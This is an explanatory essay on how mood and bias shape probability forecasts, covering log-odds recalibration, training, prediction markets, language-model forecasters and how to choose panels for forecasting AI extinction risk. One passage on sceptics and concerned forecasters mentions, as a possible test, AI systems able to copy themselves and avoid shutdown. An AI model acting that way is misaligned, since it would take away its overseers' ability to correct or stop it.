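A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has about 2.2 and 10% has about −2.2. Adding 0.8 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.2, whatever the starting point. The table shows how this shift changes forecasts of a bad event.

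| True chance | Pessimist (adds 0.8) | Optimist (subtracts 0.8) | Optimist whose mood adds 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 20% | 5% | 10% |
| 50% | 69% | 31% | 50% |
| 90% | 95% | 80% | 90% |

The same gloom that corrects an optimist's forecasts makes those of someone already calibrated too pessimistic, as in the earlier example of the two ceasefires. An employer therefore can't tell whether a person's forecasts are biased just from knowing that the person is gloomy.

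Their record does. Suppose the pessimist has forecast 300 events that have since been resolved, 100 at each probability.

| Forecast | How often the event happened | Log-odds of forecast | Log-odds of actual rate | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 10% | −1.4 | −2.2 | 0.8 |
| 69% | 50% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 95% | 90% | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

The errors differ in percentage points (10, 19 and 5) but are all the same in log-odds. To correct the pessimist's next forecast, an analyst subtracts 0.8 from its log-odds, without needing to know whether the bias came from depression, fear or a bad week. A forecast of 40%, for example, becomes 23%.

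Real forecasts take many values and real errors are less tidy, so analysts usually fit a line to the whole record:

log-odds of event = a + b × log-odds of forecast

Here *a* corrects a general lean towards good or bad outcomes, and would be −0.8 for the pessimist. The slope *b* corrects forecasts that are too extreme (*b* below 1) or too timid (*b* above 1). To check the correction, the analyst should fit it to old questions and test it on new ones.

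A short record gives only a rough estimate of the bias. If the forecaster's only error is a constant shift, the standard error of the estimate is about

1 / √(sum of p(1 − p) over the resolved questions)

where p is the true chance of each event. With an even mix of 10%, 50% and 90% events, it is 0.59 after 20 questions, so a measured bias of 0.8 could easily be chance. After 100 questions it is 0.26, which is good enough to show that there is a bias. If every event had a 1% chance, the same precision would take about 1,450 questions, which is why the method is hard to apply to rare disasters.

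### What a correction can't repair

Recalibration changes the numbers a forecaster gives, but not how they rank events by likelihood. If someone says 49% both for an event with a 10% chance and for one with a 50% chance, any correction will give the two events the same new number.

The next table compares three forecasters on an even mix of 10%, 50% and 90% events. The last one can't tell the 10% events from the 50% ones, perhaps because of poor concentration. This person would rate both kinds at their average of 30%, but pessimism raises that to 49%.

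| Forecaster | Resolution | Brier score | Brier score after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibrated | 0.107 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Optimist or pessimist (0.8 either way) | 0.107 | 0.160 | 0.143 |
| Pessimist who confuses 10% and 50% events | 0.080 | 0.195 | 0.170 |

After correction, the simple optimist and pessimist do as well as the calibrated forecaster. The third forecaster improves but still does worse, because their forecasts don't contain the information needed to separate the two kinds of event. So if depression only shifts people's probabilities, it does little lasting harm to forecasters with a long record. But recalibration can't undo any loss in their ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

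Changing moods fall between the two. Suppose a forecaster adds 0.8 on bad days, which are half of all days, and nothing on good days. An analyst who can't tell the days apart can only subtract the average, about 0.4, from every forecast. This improves the forecaster's score from 0.151 to 0.147, which is still slightly worse than 0.143. Constant gloom is therefore easier to correct than occasional gloom, although the remaining loss is small in this example.

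Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% are another problem. Their log-odds are infinite, so subtracting 0.8 changes nothing. In the Good Judgment Project, people were absolutely certain in 7.8% of their forecasts, and only 84% of those came true, compared with 90% of forecasts made with 95% confidence. An organisation could replace forecasts of 0% or 100% with the rate at which such forecasts have come true, or not allow them.

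### Training, teams and feedback

It would be better if forecasters made fewer errors in the first place. Don Moore, a co-author of the 2022 replication, and his colleagues tested whether teamwork and training could help. Over three years of the Good Judgment Project, 2,860 people made almost 500,000 forecasts on 344 questions. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of training in probability. The training warned about overconfidence and included a quiz in which people rated their confidence in each answer, then saw how accurate they had been.

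The researchers took each person's most likely outcome for a question and compared how confident they were with how often they were right.

| Condition | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

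An hour of training roughly halved overconfidence among people who worked alone, mostly by making them less confident, and the benefit lasted all year. Working in teams helped mainly by making people right more often. Among people who were trained and worked in teams, average overconfidence almost disappeared.

This measure doesn't separate optimists from pessimists. The pessimist and the optimist in the example above would both be about 81% confident and right 77% of the time, so each would look about five points overconfident. But the pessimist overestimates the chance of bad events by 11 points on average, and the optimist underestimates it by 11. Moore and colleagues' results therefore show that training makes people less sure of themselves, but not that it removes pessimism or optimism from their forecasts. An organisation worried about mood should also check whether forecasts are too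 high or too low on average, separately for good and bad events.

The effect of feedback is less clear. Everyone saw their Brier scores and a leaderboard, so the experiment had no comparison group without feedback. Two or three years of practice didn't make people better calibrated than one, which suggests that seeing more scores isn't enough. The participants were well calibrated by the standards of laboratory studies, for which Moore and colleagues cite an average overconfidence of 9%. The scoring could explain this, but so could their education, their motivation or the design of the website.

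Training also improved overall accuracy. In each of the project's four years, the Brier scores of forecasters with probability training were 6% to 12% better than those of untrained forecasters. In the last year, trained forecasters marked which lessons they had used in explaining a forecast. Forecasts based on comparison with similar past events were the most accurate, while the lessons on politics showed no benefit. This is encouraging for depressed forecasters if their main weakness is neglect of base rates, but the project didn't measure depression, so it can't show whether they benefit as much as others.

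*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, which covers the tournament's first two years, reports that training, teamwork and putting superforecasters together in elite teams all improved resolution as well as calibration. Training can therefore improve resolution, which a statistical correction can't do.

*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes a later trial among the paid online workers in the 2019 competition. The researchers randomly assigned people either to about 30 minutes of training in probability and when to trust a statistical model's forecast, or to reading popular articles about forecasting that contained no practical tips. Afterwards the trained group was more accurate (d = 0.56), which means that a randomly chosen trained forecaster would beat a randomly chosen untrained one about 65%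 of the time.

This is a large benefit for half an hour of training, and similar to the best years of the Good Judgment Project, where the effect ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6. The groups hadn't differed before the training, so the result is unlikely to come from better forecasters landing in the trained group. People who saw an animated version of the training were more accurate than those who saw a static one, but they also made slightly more forecasts per question, so some of the benefit may come from greater effort.

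### Combining forecasts

Averaging several people's forecasts can remove biases that none of them has noticed. If the optimist and the pessimist above forecast the same events, averaging their log-odds gives exactly 10%, 50% and 90%. A team with mixed moods could therefore be calibrated even if none of its members is. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares, so a team of pessimists would still be miscalibrated.

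Averages also tend to be too close to 50%. Suppose two analysts each start at 50%, and each finds an independent piece of evidence that makes an event three times as likely as not. Both say 75%, so the average is 75%. But someone who had seen both pieces would multiply the odds, get 9 to 1, and say 90%. If both analysts had found the same evidence, 75% would be right.

Benjamin and colleagues therefore corrected in both directions. They made individual forecasts less extreme, since people tend to be overconfident, and then made the combined forecast more extreme. They also gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. Their best method scored 0.307 on the scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.340 for the best method in a separate control group. They later found that it worked partly because it moved the combined forecast less far from 50% than the control group's method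 did, especially early in the season. Making the combined forecast too extreme is risky when forecasters share a bias, because multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 would turn a shared bias of 0.8 into one of 1.2.

Prediction markets, where people bet on events, combine forecasts through prices. *The knowability of the future* analysed about one million resolved contracts on four platforms and found that market probabilities were very well calibrated. As far as anyone knows, the platforms did not screen traders for mood. However, EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that the same study found systematic overestimates or underestimates in some highly consequential areas. A market can be too gloomy about wars and too hopeful about epidemics but still calibrated overall, so anyone who uses its prices should check its record on the relevant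 subject.

### Language models as forecasters

Language models are another way to get forecasts that don't depend on a person's mood. The best systems now forecast about as well as the best humans on tournament-style questions. They usually combine one or more models with software that searches for news and compares several lines of reasoning.

ForecastBench, an ongoing test created by the Forecasting Research Institute, has models forecast events that haven't happened yet, so they can't have memorised the answers. According to Epoch AI, its "market" questions come from prediction platforms, and its "dataset" questions are generated automatically from sources such as share prices and records of armed conflict. In early results, leading models did no better than the general public. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) quotes Brier scores, where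 lower is better, of 0.096 for superforecasters, 0.121 for the general public and 0.122 to 0.136 for leading models.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. The top system, made by Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. In preliminary results on dataset questions, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters.

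Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single round in 2024. The institute has to estimate statistically how those people would have done on later questions, and it agrees that these estimates get less reliable over time. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment adds that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term and from datasets, where computers have an advantage. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but both points are fair.

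The market questions have a different weakness, because entrants see the current market price and can score well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 entries on ForecastBench had done worse than the price they were given. None had reliably beaten it, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median. Those two may have similar scores on these questions mainly because both stay close to a good crowd forecast.

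The forecasting platform Metaculus has people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season, so its comparison doesn't rely on old human scores. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports how the ten best bots scored as a team against Metaculus's professional forecasters. A score of zero would mean a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score per question |
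| --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 6 points in the bots' favour to 6 or 7 in the professionals'. Either side could still have a modest advantage, but a gap as large as the one in mid-2025 is very unlikely. The choice of bots matters, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. Four of the ten professionals also ranked above every individual bot.

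Other tournaments have had similar results. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people. He reverses that judgment in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), noting that AI agents held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup. He works with one of the companies that make these agents. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems. He thinks it is still unclear how well the systems handle less traditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

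Overconfidence evidently doesn't require a human temperament. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from the betting platform Kalshi, and most did worse than someone who always gave the base rate. Newer systems are more accurate, but high accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four agents on the tournament's 104 matches. They made similar predictions and none beat the betting market, but their calibration differed sharply.

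Correcting for a constant bias also works for models, which can build up a record faster than people because they can answer thousands of questions. But the questions have to be about events whose outcomes weren't available to the model. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that tests on past events often leak the answers, and *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* cites evidence that instructing a model to disregard recent events doesn't reproduce the forecasts it would make without that information. A new version of a model may also have a different bias, so an old correction could make its forecasts worse.

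The tournament results don't show whether emotional wording shifts a model's forecasts. Models learn from text by people who were often frightened, angry or hopeful, so a question worded in a frightening way might well get a higher probability than a neutral one. An organisation can check this by asking the same model both versions many times, in separate conversations. Both versions need to state the same facts, because an alarming detail such as "three hospitals have already closed" is also evidence. If the neutral version gets 12% on average and the frightening one gets 20%, the wording has added about 0.6 to the log-odds.

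This check doesn't require waiting for outcomes, so it is useful even for remote risks. But it can't show which wording gives the more accurate forecast. If the model was already too optimistic, the frightening wording could produce the more accurate forecast, just as gloom corrects the optimist's forecasts in the example above.

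## How should forecasters of AI risk be chosen?

A track record is the best guide to a forecaster's accuracy, but nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction. Estimates of the chance that AI will cause it differ by a factor of ten or even a hundred, and an organisation that wants an estimate must choose its forecasters long before anyone knows who was right.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

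From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). It asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to estimate the risks to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and rewarded them for changing each other's minds. The table gives their median forecasts for AI, taken from a post by the institute and Rose Hadshar. A catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

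| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The specialists' 3% estimate comes from only 29 people, so it matters who signed up. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers noted that about 42% of the specialists across all fields had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement worry about AI. About half the specialists also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. If worried people are more likely to become specialists in AI risk, the higher estimates may partly reflect what drew them to the subject rather than what they learned from it.

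The two groups also expected powerful AI at different times, but this explains only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that AI able to replace human labour cheaply arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists' from 2% to 6%. The specialists' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

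Because nobody could score forecasts for 2100, the institute rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Those who predicted best gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.088%, and the top fifth of specialists (only five people) put it at 0.24%. But the superforecasters were better than the specialists only at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had spent years discussing forecasts together, and were no better at predicting specialists. The lower estimates therefore might not mean that better forecasters see less danger.

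Few participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier when their forecasts won't be tested soon. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Some participants blamed the format instead. One wrote that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details, and another wanted calls instead of comment threads.

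The wording of the question may matter more than any of this. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds ("1 in ...") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of a million. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who had thought about the subject before or were used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even a factor of 1,000 would be far larger than the gap between superforecasters and specialists.

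### The first resolved questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both superforecasters and specialists did far better than educated members of the public, whose average would have put them at about the third percentile of participants.

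They differed more on AI. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
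| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Specialists and superforecasters both expected too little progress in AI, and the superforecasters' error was larger. This may not be a reason to trust specialists more about AI, because they also expected faster progress than superforecasters in climate technology, where they were less accurate. Specialists expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot from the technology they study, so whether they are more accurate than superforecasters depends on how quickly it advances.

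The institute calls the superforecasters "more pessimistic" about AI because they expected less progress, while Karger and colleagues call the specialists more pessimistic because they expected more harm. Both descriptions are reasonable, which is a problem for the view that gloomy people make better AI forecasters, because a gloomy person might expect AI to fail or might expect it to succeed and kill everyone.

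The institute also checked whether people who had forecast the resolved questions well gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero and none was significant. With 169 people, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.2, so it can't rule out a weaker one. Luck on the 38 questions would also hide part of any real correlation. Still, an organisation that picked the most accurate forecasters in the XPT would have got roughly the same range of opinions about extinction as in the full group.

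A more useful result for building a panel is that the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Individuals did not even beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing changes and the other that the current trend continues.

### Sceptics and worried forecasters

People in a large tournament couldn't persuade each other, but a smaller group with more time might. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 AI risk sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were concerned about the risk. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds about how large the risk was by 2100.

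The sceptics' median estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that their changes had little to do with the arguments they had heard. Too little time and misunderstanding don't explain well why the groups stayed so far apart. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments.

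Sceptics and concerned participants largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and concerned participants an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They disagreed about what would happen next. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived.

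One of the best cruxes was whether an independent group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics doubted long theoretical arguments but said a demonstration would shift their views. But the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair. Most of the disagreement would therefore probably remain even if we had a perfect record of AI's abilities up to 2030.

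The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were surprisingly close. Sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and concerned participants gave 40%. Many sceptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high.

### How AI forecasts fared in 2026

More AI forecasts have resolved since then, and most predicted slower progress than occurred. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a mathematical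 problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these in September 2026.

Leaders of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd predicted faster progress than most forecasters did, but still underestimated it. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

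Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. A forecaster could therefore badly underestimate what AI can do and still be accurate about its effects on the economy, and the same may be true of the harm it causes.

People who worry about AI can also underestimate how fast it will improve. In January 2026, the best AI could complete, half the time, software tasks that take a human expert about five hours. That month Ajeya Cotra, who has long written about AI risk, made a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. Less than two months later, when Cotra wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), the estimate for a newer model was already about 12 hours, though with a confidence interval from 5 to 66.

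The AI Futures Project, a small research group, made the opposite mistake at first. Its scenario *AI 2027* describes AI automating its own development and becoming superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised that figure to about 75% in July.

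The group had meanwhile begun to shorten its forecasts. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for when a leading company would rather keep its AI than its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made only slight changes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and said they felt somewhat more confident.

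A much larger revision followed after METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR thought Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. They calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, the chance of this by November had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

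All of these forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Previously, the most bullish of them gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* that some experts now say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists other people who revised their views, including Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz adds that many people are still sceptical.

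These revisions matter, but they are new forecasts, not outcomes. Several respond to the same METR report, so they don't independently confirm each other. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the conclusion. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The revisions also show that a correction for a forecaster's bias can soon go out of date. In February, the AI Futures Project's record suggested that it expected progress too soon. If METR is right, a manager who responded by assuming that everything would take 50% longer than forecast would have made the group's August forecasts less accurate. Forecasters' bias about AI may depend at least as much on when they make the forecast as on who they are.

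### Why records settle little

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes forecasting tournaments as poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and good substitutes for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

Suppose two forecasters assess 50 independent risks. One gives each a 0.4% chance and the other gives each a 3% chance, close to the two XPT medians for extinction by AI. If none of the 50 happens, the probabilities that they had given to this result are

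0.996⁵⁰ ≈ 0.82 and 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22

The result favours the lower forecaster by less than 4 to 1. Someone who started with no preference would now be about 79% sure that the lower forecaster was right, so 50 resolved risks are far from enough to settle the question. Reaching 20 to 1 would take 114 resolved risks without a disaster. If just one of the 50 risks had happened, the evidence would favour the higher forecaster by about 2 to 1.

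The Brier score barely separates a forecaster who gives extinction a 3% chance from one who gives it 0.4%. If extinction doesn't happen, the 3% forecast scores only about 0.0009 worse. Saying 50.1% instead of 50% on an ordinary question that resolves "no" worsens a forecaster's score by about the same amount, so one slightly careless forecast about an election could offset a huge disagreement about extinction.

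The real situation is worse than the example, because there aren't 50 independent chances for AI to cause extinction, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it did. The XPT superforecasters gave humanity a 99.9999% chance of avoiding extinction from AI by 2030, and the specialists gave it 99.98%. If humanity survives until then, the result will favour the superforecasters by only 1.0002 to 1. If there is also no AI catastrophe by then, that result will favour them by 1.003 to 1.

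A record on AI's abilities builds up much faster, but it answers a different question. The risk can be split roughly into two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe, if AI is powerful)

In the institute's collaboration, sceptics and concerned participants gave similar probabilities that powerful AI will be developed by 2100. If all the risk comes from powerful AI, dividing their risk estimates by these values gives the probability that such AI, once developed, causes a catastrophe by then. This is about 0.13% for sceptics and 23% for concerned participants, and it accounts for almost all of their disagreement. AI systems' scores on mathematics tests are little help in estimating this second probability, though they help somewhat in predicting when powerful AI will arrive. If it arrives in 2028 instead of 2080, there are far more years before 2100 in which something could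 go wrong, so a sceptic who had expected slow progress ought to raise their estimate.

One way to make up for the missing record would be to judge candidates by their other forecasts. One commenter on the XPT noted that some top performers in public forecasting contests, including the group Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that these were only a handful of cases and to having already held that view. The institute's near-zero correlations are better evidence, and they favour neither higher nor lower estimates.

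### "Doomers are depressed" and "optimists are deluded"

When evidence can't settle an argument about AI risk, some people dismiss high estimates as a product of depression, while others dismiss low ones as wishful thinking. Both dismissals assume that mood has a large effect on estimates and makes them less accurate.

The institute's summaries of the XPT and the collaboration don't relate anyone's estimate to depression, anxiety or optimism. The institute lists the influence of personality as a question for future research. It noticed that the sceptics in the collaboration spent more time on each question and met more deadlines, so they may be more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. A commenter on the XPT guessed that worried participants would also score higher on neuroticism, because neurotic people tend to see the world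 as dangerous. There is little evidence yet for any of these guesses.

The one hint of a general disposition is that people in the XPT who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pandemics. Anxious people might do this, but so might calm people who think that civilisation is fragile, or people who find it unnatural to write a number as small as 0.01%. There is also evidence against a general disposition. The XPT participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed about 45 shorter-run indicators, and the sceptics in the collaboration gave a 30% chance of a terrible outcome within a thousand years, which cheerful people would be unlikely to do.

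The size of the gap also counts against both dismissals. In Hobbs and colleagues' study, severely depressed people first estimated the chance of bad events at 45% and healthy people at 36%, so their odds differed by a factor of about 1.5. The depressed football fans in Jain and colleagues' study overestimated the average team's odds of winning the World Cup by a factor of about 2.6. The table applies these factors to the XPT medians, first supposing that the superforecasters became depressed, then that the specialists had been depressed and recovered.

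| Group and change | XPT median | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 2.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, made gloomier | 0.38% | 0.55% | 1.0% |
| Specialists, made less gloomy | 3% | 2.1% | 1.2% |

Even in the last column, neither group reaches the other's starting estimate. In the collaboration, where the odds differed by a factor of about 200, such a shift would be barely noticeable. This comparison is rough, because nobody knows whether mood has the same effect on chances below 1%, and the survey with odds and percentages suggests that people's answers in that range change easily. But for mood to explain the disagreement, its effect would have to be several times larger than these studies found, and it would have to be present in nearly everyone on one side.

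Forecasters' motives are also a poor guide to their accuracy. A commenter on the collaboration argued that people who work on AI safety have a reason to believe in the danger, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. Leaders of AI companies have an obvious reason to exaggerate what their products will soon do. Yet Todd found that these leaders forecast progress more accurately than superforecasters, who had little to gain. A motive is a good reason to check a forecast, but you can't infer from it whether the forecast is right.

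### Choosing a panel

Since no single measure identifies the right person, an organisation should probably choose a panel, and choose it mainly for things it can test.

The organisation can start with AI questions that resolve within a few months. Some should be about capabilities, such as whether a model will reach a certain score, and others about harms, such as whether a hospital will report that an AI-run cyberattack closed it. The organisation should calculate signed error separately for each kind. In this invented example, two candidates have answered equal numbers of both.

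| Candidate and questions | Average forecast | How often it happened | Signed error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana, capabilities | 30% | 60% | −30 points |
| Ana, harms | 30% | 10% | +20 points |
| Ben, capabilities | 55% | 60% | −5 points |
| Ben, harms | 5% | 10% | −5 points |

Ana expects too little from AI and too much damage from it, while Ben's forecasts are slightly too low on both. If the organisation combined all the questions, Ana's errors would partly cancel, and both candidates would have a signed error of −5 points and look equally good. With enough questions, an analyst could correct each error separately.

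"Enough" is more than it seems, because AI questions tend to resolve together. If progress speeds up, nearly every capability forecast turns out too low at once. For estimating a bias, N questions whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 40 questions and a correlation of 0.2, that is only 4.5. Todd gives a real case. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, and a forecaster who guessed wrong about that one thing was wrong about many benchmarks. It helps to use questions from several years and to include some about adoption, revenue and regulation, which don't all depend on the same trend.

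Candidates should then take a short skill test, such as the Forecasting Proficiency Test. Researchers developed it with ordinary forecasting questions, and nobody knows whether it predicts accuracy on questions about extinction, but it can still screen out weak candidates. The pass mark should be fairly low because the test is less good at ranking strong candidates.

Candidates also need to know the subject. In the XPT, AI specialists assigned about two and a half times as high a probability as superforecasters did to the AI results that occurred. Atanasov and Himmelstein's comparison showed that asking people to rate their own expertise is useless. A better test is to have them explain what a benchmark measures and how a model could score well on it without being useful. They could also summarise the best argument against their own view, and someone who holds the opposing view could judge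 whether the summary is fair.

Among those who pass, the organisation should choose people with a range of prior views. It could ask everyone to estimate the risk, then invite people from the low, middle and high parts of the range. It should also recruit from different communities, because specialists from one social network, or superforecasters who have worked together for ten years, may share assumptions that none of them notices. The group could include an AI system, since the best bots in Wilson's comparison are now roughly level with professionals on short-run questions, but AI systems have no record of forecasting extinction either.

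Choosing forecasters for diversity has a drawback, because the organisation then partly determines the answer. The table illustrates this with a panel of 22 people in which every sceptic says 0.12% and every concerned member says 20%.

| Panel | Median | Mean | Average of log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 sceptics, 10 concerned | 0.12% | 9.2% | 1.3% |
| 11 of each | 10.1% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
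| 10 sceptics, 12 concerned | 20% | 11.0% | 2.2% |

Replacing two sceptics multiplies the median by more than 160. The other averages change less, but they differ by a factor of five or more, and no member of the panel believes any of them. Medians worked well for the XPT's short-run questions, where individual forecasts scattered around a value near the truth. Medians make less sense when forecasters split into two camps, one of which may be right.

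The organisation should therefore fix the group's membership and the averaging method before it sees the final forecasts. It should publish each camp's estimate next to the combined one, along with the evidence that would change that camp's mind. It should also ask forecasters for each probability as both a percentage and odds, and let them reconcile the two if they differ.

Sometimes the disagreement won't matter. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk is above 0.1%, both camps in the collaboration would support it. Superforecasters and specialists in the XPT likewise gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000 between different risks, although their estimates were far apart. If the precaution is worth taking only above 5%, the camps would disagree about it, and the people responsible would have to decide whose reasoning they find more convincing, a decision that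 averaging the estimates would only hide.

### Why mood should not be a criterion

Mood is a very weak predictor of accuracy. Yeung and colleagues' average effect corresponds to a correlation of about 0.045 and favours people who are *not* depressed, so preferring depressed applicants would probably make accuracy slightly worse. If an employer used mood to pick the better half of the applicants, the average accuracy of those chosen would be about 0.04 standard deviations higher than that of all applicants. Using past accuracy instead, with the correlation of 0.74 that Atanasov and Himmelstein found, would raise it by about 0.6.

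It is unclear whether gloom would raise or lower a forecast of AI risk, since someone who expects AI to achieve less may also expect it to do less damage. Mood also changes, so a questionnaire completed in March is a poor guide to a forecast made in October. Applicants who knew whether the employer wanted gloomy or cheerful people could also easily tailor their answers.

The law also limits screening for depression. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act generally forbids employers with 15 or more staff from asking applicants about disabilities, or giving them medical examinations, before making a conditional job offer. Depression can count as a disability, and a psychological test that reveals whether someone has a mental disorder can count as a medical examination, so including a depression questionnaire in the application would be very risky legally. After an offer,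 the employer may ask medical questions if it asks everyone entering the same kind of job, but it can't freely reject people because of their answers.

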